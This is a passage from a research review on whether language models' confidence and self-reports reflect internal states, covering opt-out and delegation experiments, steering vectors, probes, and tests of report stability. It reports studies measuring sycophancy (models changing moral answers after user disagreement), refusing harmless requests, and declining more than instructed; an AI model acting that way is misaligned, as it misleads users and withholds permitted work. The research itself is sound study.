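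Researchers also need to check whether steering changes unrelated behaviours. If "decline" is option 5, a steering vector might only make the model more likely to print a 5. Researchers can test this by applying the vector while the model answers questions where 5 is an ordinary answer.

The remaining control is task accuracy, which should stay about the same if an intervention changes only the model's confidence. Removing one of the uncertainty components found by Patel and colleagues made the model much less accurate, so that component fails this test. Researchers should measure accuracy without giving the model the option to decline. Otherwise, accuracy will change merely because the model is answering a different set of questions.

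### An experiment in four phases

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, treated declining as a process with two stages. The model forms a confidence C, then compares it with a threshold T:

P(decline) = σ((T − C)/τ)

Here σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and τ sets how gradual the change is around the threshold. The researchers used 1,000 factual questions with four options each.

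In Phase 1 the models had to answer every question. GPT-4o was right on 63.7% of them, and its confidence was measured as the probability it gave to its chosen option, rescaled for calibration. Phase 2 added a fifth option for declining to answer. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions, and its Phase 1 confidence predicted which ones it declined much better than difficulty, topic or how easily a search could find relevant text did. The fitted confidence threshold for declining was about 77%. Because Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence before they added the fifth option, that option can't have produced the signal.

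GPT-4o used this signal rather poorly. Its accuracy on the questions it still answered rose only to 69.1%. On separate questions, its confidence had an AUROC of 0.90. If the scores follow bell curves, a model with a signal that good would be right on roughly 94% of the remaining questions after declining the 56.6% it was least confident about. Part of the reason may be the prompt, which warned that some questions might have no correct answer, so the model may have been judging whether the right answer was on the list rather than whether it knew the answer.

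In Phase 3, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B with a vector built from questions the model had answered correctly in Phase 2. They subtracted the average activation for 25 low-confidence cases from the average for 25 high-confidence ones. Across layers 30 to 40, the model declined 66.5% of new questions under the strongest steering towards low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest steering towards high confidence. The effect reversed with the direction of steering and grew with its strength, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation.

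What the vector represents is less certain. "High confidence" here meant a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of declining, so the vector could encode a readiness to decline. The researchers estimated that 67% of the effect came through changes in this gap and 26% through a change in the decision rule. But the model always gave its most probable response, so it declined exactly when the gap was negative. The gap is therefore nearly the same as the decision, and we would expect it to account for most of the effect.

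More generally, if steering adds the same amount d to the model's confidence C on every question, it has the same effect on decisions as lowering the threshold T by d. The model declines when C + d < T, which is the same condition as C < T − d. Under the strongest push towards low confidence, Gemma still answered a third of the questions and got 59.2% of those right, compared with 55.1% when it had to answer every question in Phase 1. Steering changed how often the model declined far more than it improved its choice of which questions to decline.

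In Phase 4, Kumaran and colleagues changed the threshold directly by telling the models to decline whenever their confidence was below a stated percentage, from 0 to 100. Phase 1 confidence still predicted GPT-4o's decisions, and adding it to the instructed threshold more than doubled the variation explained. The fitted rule was

T₅₀ = 1.80C − 97.6

where T₅₀ is the instructed threshold at which GPT-4o declined half the time. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have T₅₀ = C. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o's T₅₀ was about 46%, so it was much more cautious than its instructions. Of the four models, only DeepSeek gave confidence and threshold about equal weight.

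### When a changed threshold looks like a failed transfer

These thresholds vary a good deal between models. In Phase 2, Gemma's threshold was about 38%, half of GPT-4o's, and Gemma declined 27% of the same questions. Kumaran and colleagues left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because it declined only 4%. A researcher who looked only at such a model's decisions might conclude that it had no usable confidence signal.

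A change in the model's threshold for answering can greatly weaken the correlation between answering and being right, even if the confidence signal is just as good. Suppose a model's confidence is evenly distributed between 0 and 1 and perfectly calibrated. Its AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones is then 0.83, regardless of the threshold. If the model declines whenever its confidence is below t, the correlation between answering and being right is √(t(1 − t)). With a threshold of 0.5, the correlation is 0.50. If the threshold drops to 0.02 on a new task, the correlation falls to 0.14, while the AUROC is still 0.83.

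Wording alone can have this effect. The Phase 4 prompt that worked for GPT-4o hardly affected Gemma, which declined under 5% of questions at most thresholds. The researchers then wrote 20 paraphrases, and with 13 of them Gemma declined more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%. They used the most effective one, and Gemma's decisions then followed its confidence. They had chosen that prompt for how Gemma responded to the threshold, not to its confidence, so the choice didn't guarantee this result.

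Researchers should vary the model's threshold for declining, through instructions or rewards, before concluding that transfer failed. They can also record the probability of declining, which may still track confidence even when the model never declines.

### Delegating to a teammate

Rewards set the threshold in the animal experiments, and a similar design works for language models. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) had models play a game in which they could answer each question or delegate it to a teammate, and the team's goal was to get as many right as possible. A record of 50 earlier questions showed how often the teammate had been right. The best policy is to delegate whenever the model's chance of being right is below the teammate's accuracy, so a better teammate means a higher threshold. Nearly all the models delegated more to better teammates.

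Ackerman tested 17 models from 2024 and 2025 on four sets of questions, factual and scientific, each in multiple-choice and short-answer form. The main measure was the correlation between a model's decision to answer a question and whether it had answered that question correctly in an earlier test, controlling for surface cues such as topic, length and estimated difficulty for people. Many models had significant correlations, and newer ones generally did better, but the highest correlation was 0.3 and few models succeeded on all four sets.

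A correlation of 0.3 is stronger than it sounds, because the AUROCs of the models' answer probabilities were only between 0.5 and 0.75. Even at 0.75, a model that used its signal as well as possible would reach a correlation of only about 0.37 if half its answers were right. Ackerman therefore also compared decisions with the entropy of the earlier answers, which doesn't penalise a model for confident mistakes. With this measure, the highest correlation rose to nearly 0.5.

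The models' thresholds for answering probably hid part of the signal. OpenAI's models were strongly biased towards answering, which Ackerman suggests may explain GPT-5's weak result. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know* describes how a strong bias in these decisions can mask a signal that is present on only a few questions.

Bias can't account for everything, however. Nearly 30% of the surface cues that predicted delegation predicted it in the wrong direction. Several models, for example, were more likely to delegate questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at them. Models also changed nearly 30% of their answers between the earlier test and the game, so their confidence may have changed too. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet helped its team beat the better of the two players working alone, by 5.4 points on one set and 8.6 on another.

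Response competition could also explain these results, as in the monkey studies. The model may choose the token for delegating simply because no answer has much probability. Ackerman tested this by first asking some of the models only whether they wanted to answer, then showing them the question again if they did. This resembles Brown's last experiment, in which the monkeys chose before the test appeared. The correlations were smaller but generally persisted.

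### One direction for answering, reporting and delegating

Ackerman's game shows what a model does with its confidence but not which internal signal it uses. *Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B* (2026) looks for that signal and tests it across tasks. The researchers found directions that tracked the uncertainty of the model's answers to factual multiple-choice questions. The same directions carried over to other datasets, to the model's stated confidence and to its decisions about delegating.

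Steering along these directions changed how much the model delegated, although the researchers had found the directions in a task with no option to delegate. This is an important difference from the work of Kumaran and colleagues, who built and used their vector in the same task. Ablation gave weaker and more selective evidence. The researchers conclude that the directions are sufficient to influence delegation but "not uniquely necessary", as in the example of the two copies.

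A weak ablation effect could mean that the model has backups, or that it normally relies on something else and the steering forced an unusual route. The model may also compensate for interference. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* reports that Llama-3.3-70B sometimes corrected itself mid-answer after steering had pulled it off topic, returning to the task while the steering was still active. Smaller models rarely did so. The experiment tested topics rather than confidence, but it is a reason to be cautious about interpreting a weak effect in a large model.

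According to *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models*, training Llama 3.1 8B only on choices between answering and delegating also improved the match between its stated confidence and its answer uncertainty. Interventions on the relevant directions changed the stated confidence while largely preserving accuracy, so they passed one of the main controls. By contrast, the models studied by Steyvers and colleagues did not transfer what they had learned between stating confidence and comparing questions. The tasks and models differed, so it is hard to say why one kind of training generalised and the other didn't.

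### Do answers and confidence come from the same parts of the model?

A model might have a separate system for judging its answers, or its confidence might be a by-product of producing them. Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SCIURus* on eight models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. They trained probes on the last layer to predict how often each model would answer a question correctly, then damaged the models and checked whether the same damage affected both the probes' predictions and the models' answers.

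In one experiment they blanked out the subject of a question, such as "Google Street View", and then restored the original activation at one place at a time. If m is the probability of the correct answer and p is the probe's output, their prediction was

(m_restored − m_blanked) / (m_original − m_blanked) = (p_restored − p_blanked) / (p_original − p_blanked)

If restoring one layer brings back half of the lost probability, it should also bring back half of the lost confidence. This prediction explained more than 60% of the variation in most cases. The probe came from a different set of trivia questions, so this is also a modest test of transfer.

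In another experiment, Teplica and colleagues switched off one part of a layer at a time. When switching off a part reduced accuracy more, it also tended to change the probe's output more. This relationship was stronger than expected by chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset, but it explained a median of only 33% of the variation.

These results count against a wholly separate confidence system, but they are weak evidence for a shared signal. The probe reads the same final activation that the model uses to produce its answer, so serious damage anywhere earlier in the model is likely to affect both the probe's reading and the answer. Teplica and colleagues acknowledge that switching off an early or late layer sometimes leaves the model unable to write coherent text. They also compared answers with confidence only within each dataset, which doesn't test whether trivia and science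 questions depend on the same parts of the model.

The answer and the probe's confidence mostly pass through the same places in the model, but they can move in opposite directions. When a question contained its own answer, as with the owner of Google Street View, restoring the word "Google" made the correct answer less likely but raised the probe's confidence.

### A shared state or a shared correlate?

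The best evidence for a shared state is that steering Llama-3.3-70B along a direction found while it was answering questions also changed what it delegated. A surface cue in the wording of the questions could not explain this, because steering does not change the wording. Two other findings also support a shared state. Delegation training carried over to stated confidence, and Phase 1 confidence predicted later decisions to decline.

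Even if all of this is true, the direction might represent something that merely accompanies uncertainty, such as unfamiliar subject matter or a general inclination to hedge. Steering along a direction for either could make a model delegate more. The directions in Llama-3.3-70B did come to be associated with output about abstaining, which is what one would expect if they represent hedging, but also if the model turns uncertainty into a decision to abstain. *Language Models Can Coarsely Modulate Entropy Under Instruction* reports an experiment in which models were told to be more or less certain on questions with no correct answer. It found a direction that changed the entropy of the output even without the instruction, which adds to the concern because it suggests that steering can change how certain a model looks even when there is no answer for it to know.

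There may also be more than one signal. Kumaran and colleagues found that stated confidence and answer probability each helped predict when a model declined to answer, in all four models, though the two correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. Miao and Ungar (2026) found that the directions for calibration and stated confidence were at right angles in three models and four datasets. Right angles alone are weak evidence of separate signals, as Ying and colleagues showed for truth probes, but a single state behind every response should have produced closer agreement.

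On balance, the experiments support the idea that a shared signal influences several ways of responding to factual questions, but they don't yet show that the model has a single state of uncertainty. They mostly varied what the model had to do with its confidence, and much less the kind of thinking that produced it. Probes lose most of their signal when the kind of thinking changes. Ackerman's game included scientific reasoning, but involved no intervention on activations.

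A stricter experiment would swap values between problems instead of adding a constant. Researchers would take a direction learned on trivia and replace each arithmetic problem's value along it with the value from another problem. If the model used the same signal in both tasks, its choice of which problems to delegate should follow the swapped values, while its answers should stay the same when it has to give one. The problems would also have to separate uncertainty from properties that often accompany it, such as unfamiliarity. They could include sums with strange-looking numbers that the model reliably gets right and ordinary-looking sums that it answers inconsistently. Values along the direction would be higher on the strange-looking sums if it tracked unfamiliarity, and higher on the ordinary-looking ones if it tracked uncertainty.

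## Do a model's reported states hold when the question or context changes?

A self-report is what a model says about its own state, such as "I'm 70% sure" or a rating of 5 out of 7 for strain. Reports can depend on the wording of a question just as probes can depend on the format of a prompt, so researchers can use transfer tests on reports too. They change the question or its context and check whether the report changes only when it should. Reports of strain are harder to test than a probe for correctness because there is no answer key to check them against.

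### Invariance and sensitivity

A model's stated confidence in an answer should stay the same if researchers reword the request, reorder the options, translate everything into French or add an unrelated conversation beforehand. If they reverse a scale from 1 to 7, a rating of r should become 8 − r. A report that passes these tests is invariant. It should also be sensitive, meaning that it changes when the state presumably does, for example because the question is harder or the situation is different.

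A model's reports are of little use unless they both stay stable when a question is reworded and change when something relevant does, such as the question's difficulty. A model that answers "7 out of 10" to everything is consistent, but its ratings carry no information. Comparing the two kinds of change on the same scale helps. Suppose a model's confidence ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5 across paraphrases. If the average rating falls by 3 points from easy questions to hard ones, a single rating is informative. If it falls by 0.4, rewording a question affects the rating about as much as making it harder.

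*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) contains an extreme case of invariance without sensitivity. It compares how often models deny being conscious under five framings of the question. For OLMo, an openly developed model, the denial rates differed by only 0.4 percentage points before training, when the model could not yet understand the question. They differed by at least 31.6 points from the first billion tokens of training onwards, and by 43.2 points after four trillion.

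### Question order, paraphrase and history

Several large tests of whether models' self-reports stay consistent use personality questionnaires. These cover lasting traits, which a short conversation shouldn't change, so consistency should be easier than for passing states. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, gave models two standard questionnaires, with items rated from 1 to 5, in 250 random orders. They asked the questions one at a time and kept the earlier questions and answers in the conversation. The main experiments used no random sampling, so differences between runs came from the question order.

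Even models with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3. Their answers were therefore not invariant, but a model that answers 4 nine times out of ten and 5 the tenth time has a standard deviation of 0.3. The researchers did not test people on the same 250 orders, so the result doesn't show that models are less stable than people. Rewriting the items to suit language models changed the variation little.

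Larger models were more consistent. They also gave more extreme ratings, and a rating close to 5 has little room to vary, so some of the improvement may reflect lower sensitivity, as Tosato and colleagues recognise. When models could reason before answering, their ratings usually varied more between runs, although several models gave their chosen ratings a higher probability. A high probability for one rating is therefore poor evidence that the model would repeat it in another context.

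Conversation history, meaning the earlier questions and answers, made the ratings more variable in 19 models with fewer than 50 billion parameters but less variable in four larger ones. Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues found in *CAPE* that history made seven models more consistent. But a model that can see its earlier answers can match them whatever its state, so consistency within one conversation is weaker evidence than consistency between separate ones.

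### A tool that does nothing

A stricter test keeps the model's task the same but changes what the context implies about the model's state. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) had four leading models from late 2025 submit data to a system that rejected every submission, each time for a new reason. With every action, the models also had to rate their state from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

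In one condition, the models could use a tool described as resetting their internal processing and relieving built-up strain, but it only returned a message that the reset was complete. In the control condition, they could instead use a tool that checked the system's status. In a third condition, the reset tool kept its soothing description but returned a more neutral message. The table shows the average change in the rating between a model's use of the tool and its next action.

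| Model | Reset tool | Status check | Reset tool, neutral message |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 | −0.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 | −1.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 | −1.65 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 | −1.59 |

The models chose when to use the tools, which complicates these comparisons. The reset tool's description included an invitation to use it when strain was high, and unusually high ratings tend to be followed by lower ones even without a reset. Szeider argues that the status check controls for this, but its description contained no such invitation, and Opus used it only 10 times and Gemini only 11.

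Ratings over whole sessions are better evidence because Szeider, not the model, decided which tool was available. Grok's average rating rose by 2.78 points with the status tool and 1.26 with the reset tool between the first ten actions and those after the fortieth. The rise was also smaller with the reset tool for the other three models, though only slightly for Gemini. The ratings were evidently sensitive to something, since they rose as rejections accumulated, but they were not invariant to the available tool.

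Szeider then told the models that any language about strain was cosmetic and that their ratings should reflect only whether submissions were succeeding. Gemini's ratings still fell by 2.41 after it used the reset tool, and Grok's fell by 1.12. Opus stopped using the tool, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely to give a clear result. Obedience to the tool's description therefore can't explain the whole effect.

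### When the state itself may have changed

Szeider points out that the ratings might have been accurate. A patient who reports less pain after taking a sugar pill may really be in less pain, and a soothing description might likewise have changed something inside the model. Either way, the ratings are a poor measure of how the task was going, because they changed while it did not. They are also a poor measure of the model's state if that state stayed the same, but the experiment had no other way to measure it.

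*PTCBENCH* (2026) reports that models' personality ratings barely varied over five neutral trials but shifted when the prompt described particular places or events. That shift is a failure if the questionnaire is meant to measure lasting traits, though a shift after bad news might be the correct response to a question about mood. Researchers should decide before the test which changes could plausibly affect the state, because almost any result is easy to excuse afterwards.

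One way to check whether a state has changed is to look for its other effects. If the reset tool reduced strain, the models might also have become less willing to switch tasks when offered a different one. If only the rating changed, that would suggest the tool had affected the models' reports but not the strain itself.

A model's report may describe a persona rather than the model itself. If the model is writing as a nervous student, for example, "I'm worried" may be a correct description of the student. In *When Models Examine Themselves* (2026), models described their own processing at length and finished with a single word. Under a neutral prompt, all 34 final words described experience, such as "wondering". When the prompt stated that there was only processing and no inner life, 91% of the final words were mechanical. Each prompt may have set up a different character, so it is unclear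 whether either set of words describes the model itself.

A model's self-report can also stay nearly the same while its behaviour changes. *Stable Personas* (2026) describes long conversations in which models played assigned characters. For the most pronounced characters, the models' self-ratings rose by only 0.20 points on average between the 6th and 18th turns, while observers' ratings of how strongly the models expressed the character fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on the form of the prompt.

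### Reliability and validity

Psychologists call a measure reliable if it gives similar results when repeated on something that hasn't changed, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A measure can easily be reliable without being valid. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), models played patients and filled in a clinical questionnaire. For 30% of the combinations of question and condition, a model gave the same score in all 50 runs. But the scores were inaccurate compared with published results for the patients.

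*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of the two properties. Contreras wrote 300 questions about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers, and asked each of 25 models every question 30 times. The answers formed five traits, each with an internal consistency of at least 0.93 out of 1. Then 151 people rated the same traits in samples of the models' ordinary responses.

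The average correlation between the models' self-descriptions and the human ratings was 0.09. Some of this could be due to noise, because two measures can't be expected to correlate more strongly than

√(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

The human ratings had reliabilities between 0.31 and 0.62, which limits the correlation to about 0.55 for the noisiest trait and 0.78 for the least noisy. The result is far below either limit. Wordiness had the highest correlation, at 0.40, but with only 25 models this was not clearly different from zero. The correlation for caution was −0.14, although people rated that trait the most reliably. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, described itself as much less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded.

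These correlations compare models with one another. A model might report inaccurately how cautious it is compared with other models, yet report correctly when its own caution rises or falls. Contreras's result is therefore strong evidence against ranking models by their self-descriptions, but much weaker evidence about whether a model can report changes in its own state.

### Different measures of the same state

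In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske pointed out that two measures may agree because they share a method, not because they measure the same thing. They therefore required that different measures of one state agree more closely than measures of different states. To check this, researchers need at least two states and two methods.

For example, researchers can measure each of two states, uncertainty and boredom, in two ways. The model can rate the state from 1 to 7, or it can make a choice that should depend on the state, by declining a question when uncertain or switching to another topic when bored. They record all four measures in several hundred situations and correlate them. The figures below are invented.

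| Pair of measures | What they share | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty rating, uncertainty choice | State | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Boredom rating, boredom choice | State | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Uncertainty rating, boredom rating | Method | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Uncertainty choice, boredom choice | Method | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Uncertainty rating, boredom choice | Neither | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Boredom rating, uncertainty choice | Neither | 0.12 | 0.08 |

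Model A meets the requirement. Model B mostly gives high numbers in some situations and low ones in others, whatever the question is about. Its ratings could still be perfectly reliable. Measures of different states should correlate less than two measures of the same state, but the correlation doesn't have to be zero, since a model might really be more bored by questions it can't answer.

No experiment described here fills in the whole table for a language model, but some fill in parts of it. Contreras measured the same intended traits with direct statements ("I tend to...") and with multiple-choice scenarios. The two methods' rankings of the models were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07, even though this comparison should have produced the highest correlations.

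Contreras also found agreement that seems to be due to a shared method. On a trait covering how helpful and engaged a model is, models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with ratings by other language models but only 0.18 with ratings by people, though both groups rated the models' ordinary responses. The language models may share an idea of what a good assistant sounds like. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.04), and it was one of several possible comparisons.

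In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight small models rate four of their passing states (happiness, interest, focus and impulsiveness) at each turn of 100 conversations. The four ratings tended to rise and fall together, with an average correlation of 0.23, but probes for the same states showed no such pattern. The models' self-ratings were also related almost as closely to their ratings of the user as to their ratings of "the assistant", and for focus the link with the user ratings was stronger. Much of each rating may therefore reflect the general tone of the conversation.

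Developers already use ratings of this kind. Martorell and Bianchi note that Anthropic's welfare assessments for its 2026 models ask the models to rate their own sentiment on a numerical scale. Repeating the question in many contexts would test whether the rating stays the same, but a model trained to sound content could easily pass. A welfare assessment also needs situations that ought to lower the rating, and a second measure such as a choice between tasks. Models may not pass even the repetition test, since Tagliabue and Dung found in 2025 that models' answers to a welfare scale changed when the questions were reworded without changing their meaning.

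### Reports and behaviour

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 models' answers to personality questionnaires with their behaviour in tasks adapted from psychology. The tasks measured risk-taking in a card game, social bias, two aspects of honesty about confidence, and sycophancy, measured as how often a model changed its answer to a moral dilemma after seeing that the user disagreed. Only about 24% of the links between traits and behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction expected from research on people, compared with the 50% that guessing would give.

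The researchers then told the models to play an agreeable character. Self-rated agreeableness rose so sharply that it reliably identified which answers came from the character. Sycophancy, which should rise with agreeableness, mostly failed to identify them, though it had a significant effect with one wording of the prompt. The persona changed the models' self-descriptions far more than their behaviour.

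However, broad traits predict specific behaviour poorly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20, while people's stated intentions about a specific behaviour correlate with it at about 0.47. A follow-up paper, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), therefore asked 11 models about their intentions and attitudes towards the exact behaviour they were about to be tested on. It varied the random seed, the system prompt and other settings, and calculated the correlations between answers and behaviour within each model.

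When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the correlation was 0.67 for honesty, 0.47 for sycophancy and 0.22 for the card game. The broad personality traits still predicted almost nothing, so some of the earlier failure came from asking the wrong questions. But the models could see their own answers when they began the task, and asking them about a policy, such as playing cautiously, tended to make them adopt it. The reports may have influenced the behaviour instead of describing an existing disposition.

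Separate conversations remove that influence. The link then disappeared for sycophancy but remained for honesty and social bias. The models' sycophancy itself was not consistent between conversations, so there was no stable behaviour for the report to predict. A failed prediction in such a case does not necessarily mean the report was inaccurate.

For social bias, the correlation within a conversation was −0.59, so models that stated a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes then gave more stereotyped answers. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected this, since people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it, and they counted it as agreement with theory. The stated intentions do carry information about behaviour on this task, but anyone who took them at face value would draw the opposite conclusion. Including the task lowers the overall correlation from 0.40 to 0.25.

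### Does a model's confidence concern itself?

A model's confidence reports may be stable, vary with difficulty and predict errors fairly well, yet contain nothing specific to that model. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) tested this with 20 models and six benchmarks covering facts, general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific code. They asked each model whether it could answer each question, usually before it tried, and accepted only yes or no. "Individuated" metacognition would be a model's knowledge of its own abilities beyond what all the models' judgements share.

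On the factual questions, a single shared scale accounted for about 55% of the variation in confidence. The models largely agreed on which questions were hard and differed mainly in how readily they answered yes. Models in the opt-out experiments similarly differed in their thresholds for declining. The pattern was weaker for knowledge and law questions, and a single scale did not fit mathematics and code well.

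Moran and Whiting then compared the models in pairs. If model A reports that it can answer a question and model B reports that it can't, A should be more likely to answer correctly. They measured this with a rank correlation, where 1 would mean that the more confident model always did better and 0 that confidence did not predict which model did better. The average was 0.037 for factual questions and 0.025 for one set of mathematical problems. For pairs of models with similar overall accuracy, even this small relationship disappeared, except on a second set of mathematical problems.

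On that second set the average was 0.072, and it did not shrink for equally accurate models. Moran and Whiting traced the effect to pairs in which only one model had been trained to reason at length. The reasoning models were often solving the problem before they said whether they could. Moran and Whiting do not count this as metacognition, which they define as judging an ability without using it. That definition seems too narrow for many purposes, because a person who tries to recall a spelling before saying whether they know it also learns something about themselves.

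The reports can still be useful despite this finding, because a shared judgement of difficulty helps to predict errors. In Moran and Whiting's own figures for factual questions, the share of all models that said yes predicted whether Claude 3 Haiku would be right with an AUROC of 0.750, compared with 0.622 for Claude 3 Haiku's own judgement averaged over 20 attempts. The shared judgement did better in six of seven such comparisons, and the seventh was practically a tie. It can help decide which answers a person should check, but not which of two equally good models should answer.

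Accurate confidence should be largely shared, because the models tend to fail on the same questions. On the factual benchmark, a single scale explained about 68% of the variation in their performance. Moran and Whiting accept this but reply that the confidence and performance scales match poorly on the questions that matter. The correlation between the scales was 0.59 over all the factual questions and 0.23 without those on which nearly all the models agreed. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because removing the easiest and hardest questions leaves less variation in difficulty for confidence to track.

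In the animal experiments' terms, a question's difficulty is a public cue. These reports seem to rely on it heavily, though they may also use a private cue. Kadavath and colleagues found that a small part of P(IK) was specific to each model, but they had trained their models to predict their own success, and P(IK) was a probability rather than a yes or no.

A yes-or-no answer can also leave out information that the model has already produced. Moran and Whiting trained a simple classifier to predict correctness from features of the question and of the reasoning a model wrote before judging its confidence, such as the number of hedging words. The classifier beat the model's own repeated judgements on three of the six benchmarks, most clearly on legal questions, where it scored 0.788 and the model scored 0.474. It had the advantage of learning from marked answers, and it scored 0.662 using features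 of the question alone. The rest of the improvement came from the model's reasoning, which contained signs of error that its final answer did not reflect.

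## Do the reports follow the internal signal?

A self-report can be reliable without being valid, and collecting more reports of the same kind won't reveal that it is invalid. To check a self-report, researchers need evidence about the internal state that doesn't come from the model's reports, such as a probe reading or a change they have made to the activations.

That evidence must not depend on the report. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) discusses a method in which one copy of a model describes an activation in English and a second copy turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards the pair when the result is close to the original, so a false description can succeed if it contains enough information to identify the activation. Self-reports have the same weakness. If a model rated its boredom at 8 whenever it was uncertain,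 the rating would identify a real state but mislabel it as boredom.

The evidence should also come from activations computed before the question. Someone who asks how content a model was during a task wants to know about its state during the task, but the model computes new activations for the question's tokens and answers directly from those. It can still draw on the earlier activations, but it may not.

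### Ratings compared with probes

Martorell and Bianchi's experiment, discussed in the last section, was mainly designed to compare each rating with probe readings from before and after the question. It used eight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each held 100 ten-turn conversations with another model, which played a user with a topic such as sourdough baking or a rejected job application.

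After each reply, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model to rate, for example, "how happy you are right now, from 0 to 9". The question appeared only in the copy, so it couldn't affect later turns. They defined the rating as the average of the ten digits, weighted by the model's probability for each.

For the happiness probe, the model answered 20 to 24 neutral questions under an instruction to be happy and again under an instruction to be sad. The probe's direction came from the difference between the average activations under the two instructions, adjusted for how much each activation value varied. The probes for interest, focus and impulsiveness were built in the same way. The table compares readings from three places across the 32 combinations of model and concept.

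| Place of the probe reading | Pairs with a significant positive link to the rating | Rating variance explained in those pairs | Rating variance explained in all 32 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply before the question | 13 | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Start of the next ordinary reply, with no rating question | 4 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Start of the answer to the rating question | 19 | 13.6% | 8.4% |

The ratings followed the probe scores taken after the question much more closely than those taken before it. Over the ten turns, average ratings for happiness, interest and focus rose by 0.46 to 0.86 points, while the probe scores for the replies fell by 0.33 to 0.63 standard deviations.

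The rating question shifted the probe scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with the start of the next ordinary reply. A question about the length of the previous reply shifted them just as much, so the emotional subject is probably not the cause. Both questions required a bare number as the answer, which could explain the shift.

After the rating question, the scores shifted by a large amount and also largely lost their order across conversations. Scores at the start of two consecutive ordinary replies had a median correlation of 0.50, but scores after the rating question had a median correlation of only 0.12 with those at the start of the next ordinary reply. A large shift alone would not necessarily have spoiled the measurement, because if every score had moved by the same amount, the happiest conversations would still have had the highest scores.

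Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that the readings after the question may partly detect the coming rating, because they come from the same position that produces the digit. The happiness rating was only weakly related to the happiness probe when the probe was read after the question about length, which shows that the stronger link depends on the question. We would expect this if the question brings up the relevant state, but also if the probe detects the answer.

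### Steering the ratings

Martorell and Bianchi then steered the models along each probe's direction throughout the conversation, the question and the answer. The rating changed significantly in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 pairs and in the opposite direction in two. Ratings differed between steering towards the low and high ends by an average of 2.1 points for happiness and 0.9 to 1.0 for the other concepts.

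Some of this effect may be general disruption from steering. The researchers tried 20 random directions of the same size in the two smallest Llama models. The probe's direction had a larger effect than any of them in only four of eight cases. In the smallest model, steering along the interest direction changed the interest rating by 0.70 points, while steering along one random direction changed it by 3.83.

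The experiments on the 3-billion-parameter Llama model also varied when the steering took place. Steering only before the question barely changed the rating for three of the four concepts, although it moved the probe scores for the last reply by at least nine standard deviations. For the fourth, focus, it produced 29% of the full effect. Steering from the question onwards produced 68–104% of the full effect. This is the most direct evidence that the ratings depended little on the model's earlier state, but it comes from one small model. Asking the model how it had felt while writing its last reply did very little to make the ratings reflect that state.

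A rating should follow its own concept's probe more closely than the other three. This happened in 9 of the 32 pairs, and picking a probe at random would give 8. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the happiness rating had an association of 0.77 with the interest probe and 0.10 with the happiness probe. The count slightly understates the match, because the ratings were more strongly associated with their own probes than with probes the researchers assigned by shuffling the pairings (p = 0.013). Larger models did no better on this measure, though the largest had only 27 billion parameters.

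### Do the probes measure the intended states?

If the probes were poor, we could conclude little about the ratings from a weak link between the two. Martorell and Bianchi therefore tested the probes in two ways without using ratings. They steered pairs of replies in opposite directions and asked another model which one sounded happier, more interested and so on. It picked the intended reply 63–97% of the time, with a median of 82%. They also told the models to reply in, for example, the happiest or the saddest way possible, then removed the instruction and applied the probe. The scores differed significantly in the expected direction in 31 of 32 pairs.

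These tests show that the probes measure how happy or bored a reply sounds, but not that they measure a mood separate from tone. The training instructions for sadness, for instance, asked for subdued wording. Earlier work also found that emotion probes respond to the emotions of any character in a text, so a sympathetic reply to an unhappy user might score as sad.

Martorell and Bianchi respond that if a rating does not follow even the emotion in the model's previous reply, it is a poor measure of that emotion. This is a fair objection to using the ratings to measure expressed emotion. The ratings could still follow some other state that the probes missed, but nobody has identified one. The experiment also did not let the model reason before giving a rating, and it used only one wording for each concept.

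### Injecting a known concept

Researchers can avoid relying on a probe by creating the state themselves. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, calls this method concept injection. To get a vector for a concept, Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activation for the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the concept word, and subtracted the average activation for other words. Lindsey then added this vector to the model's activations while asking whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. Lindsey also told the model that researchers could inject thoughts and would do so on only some trials.

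Lindsey requires four things of an introspective report:

- Accuracy: the description of the state is true.
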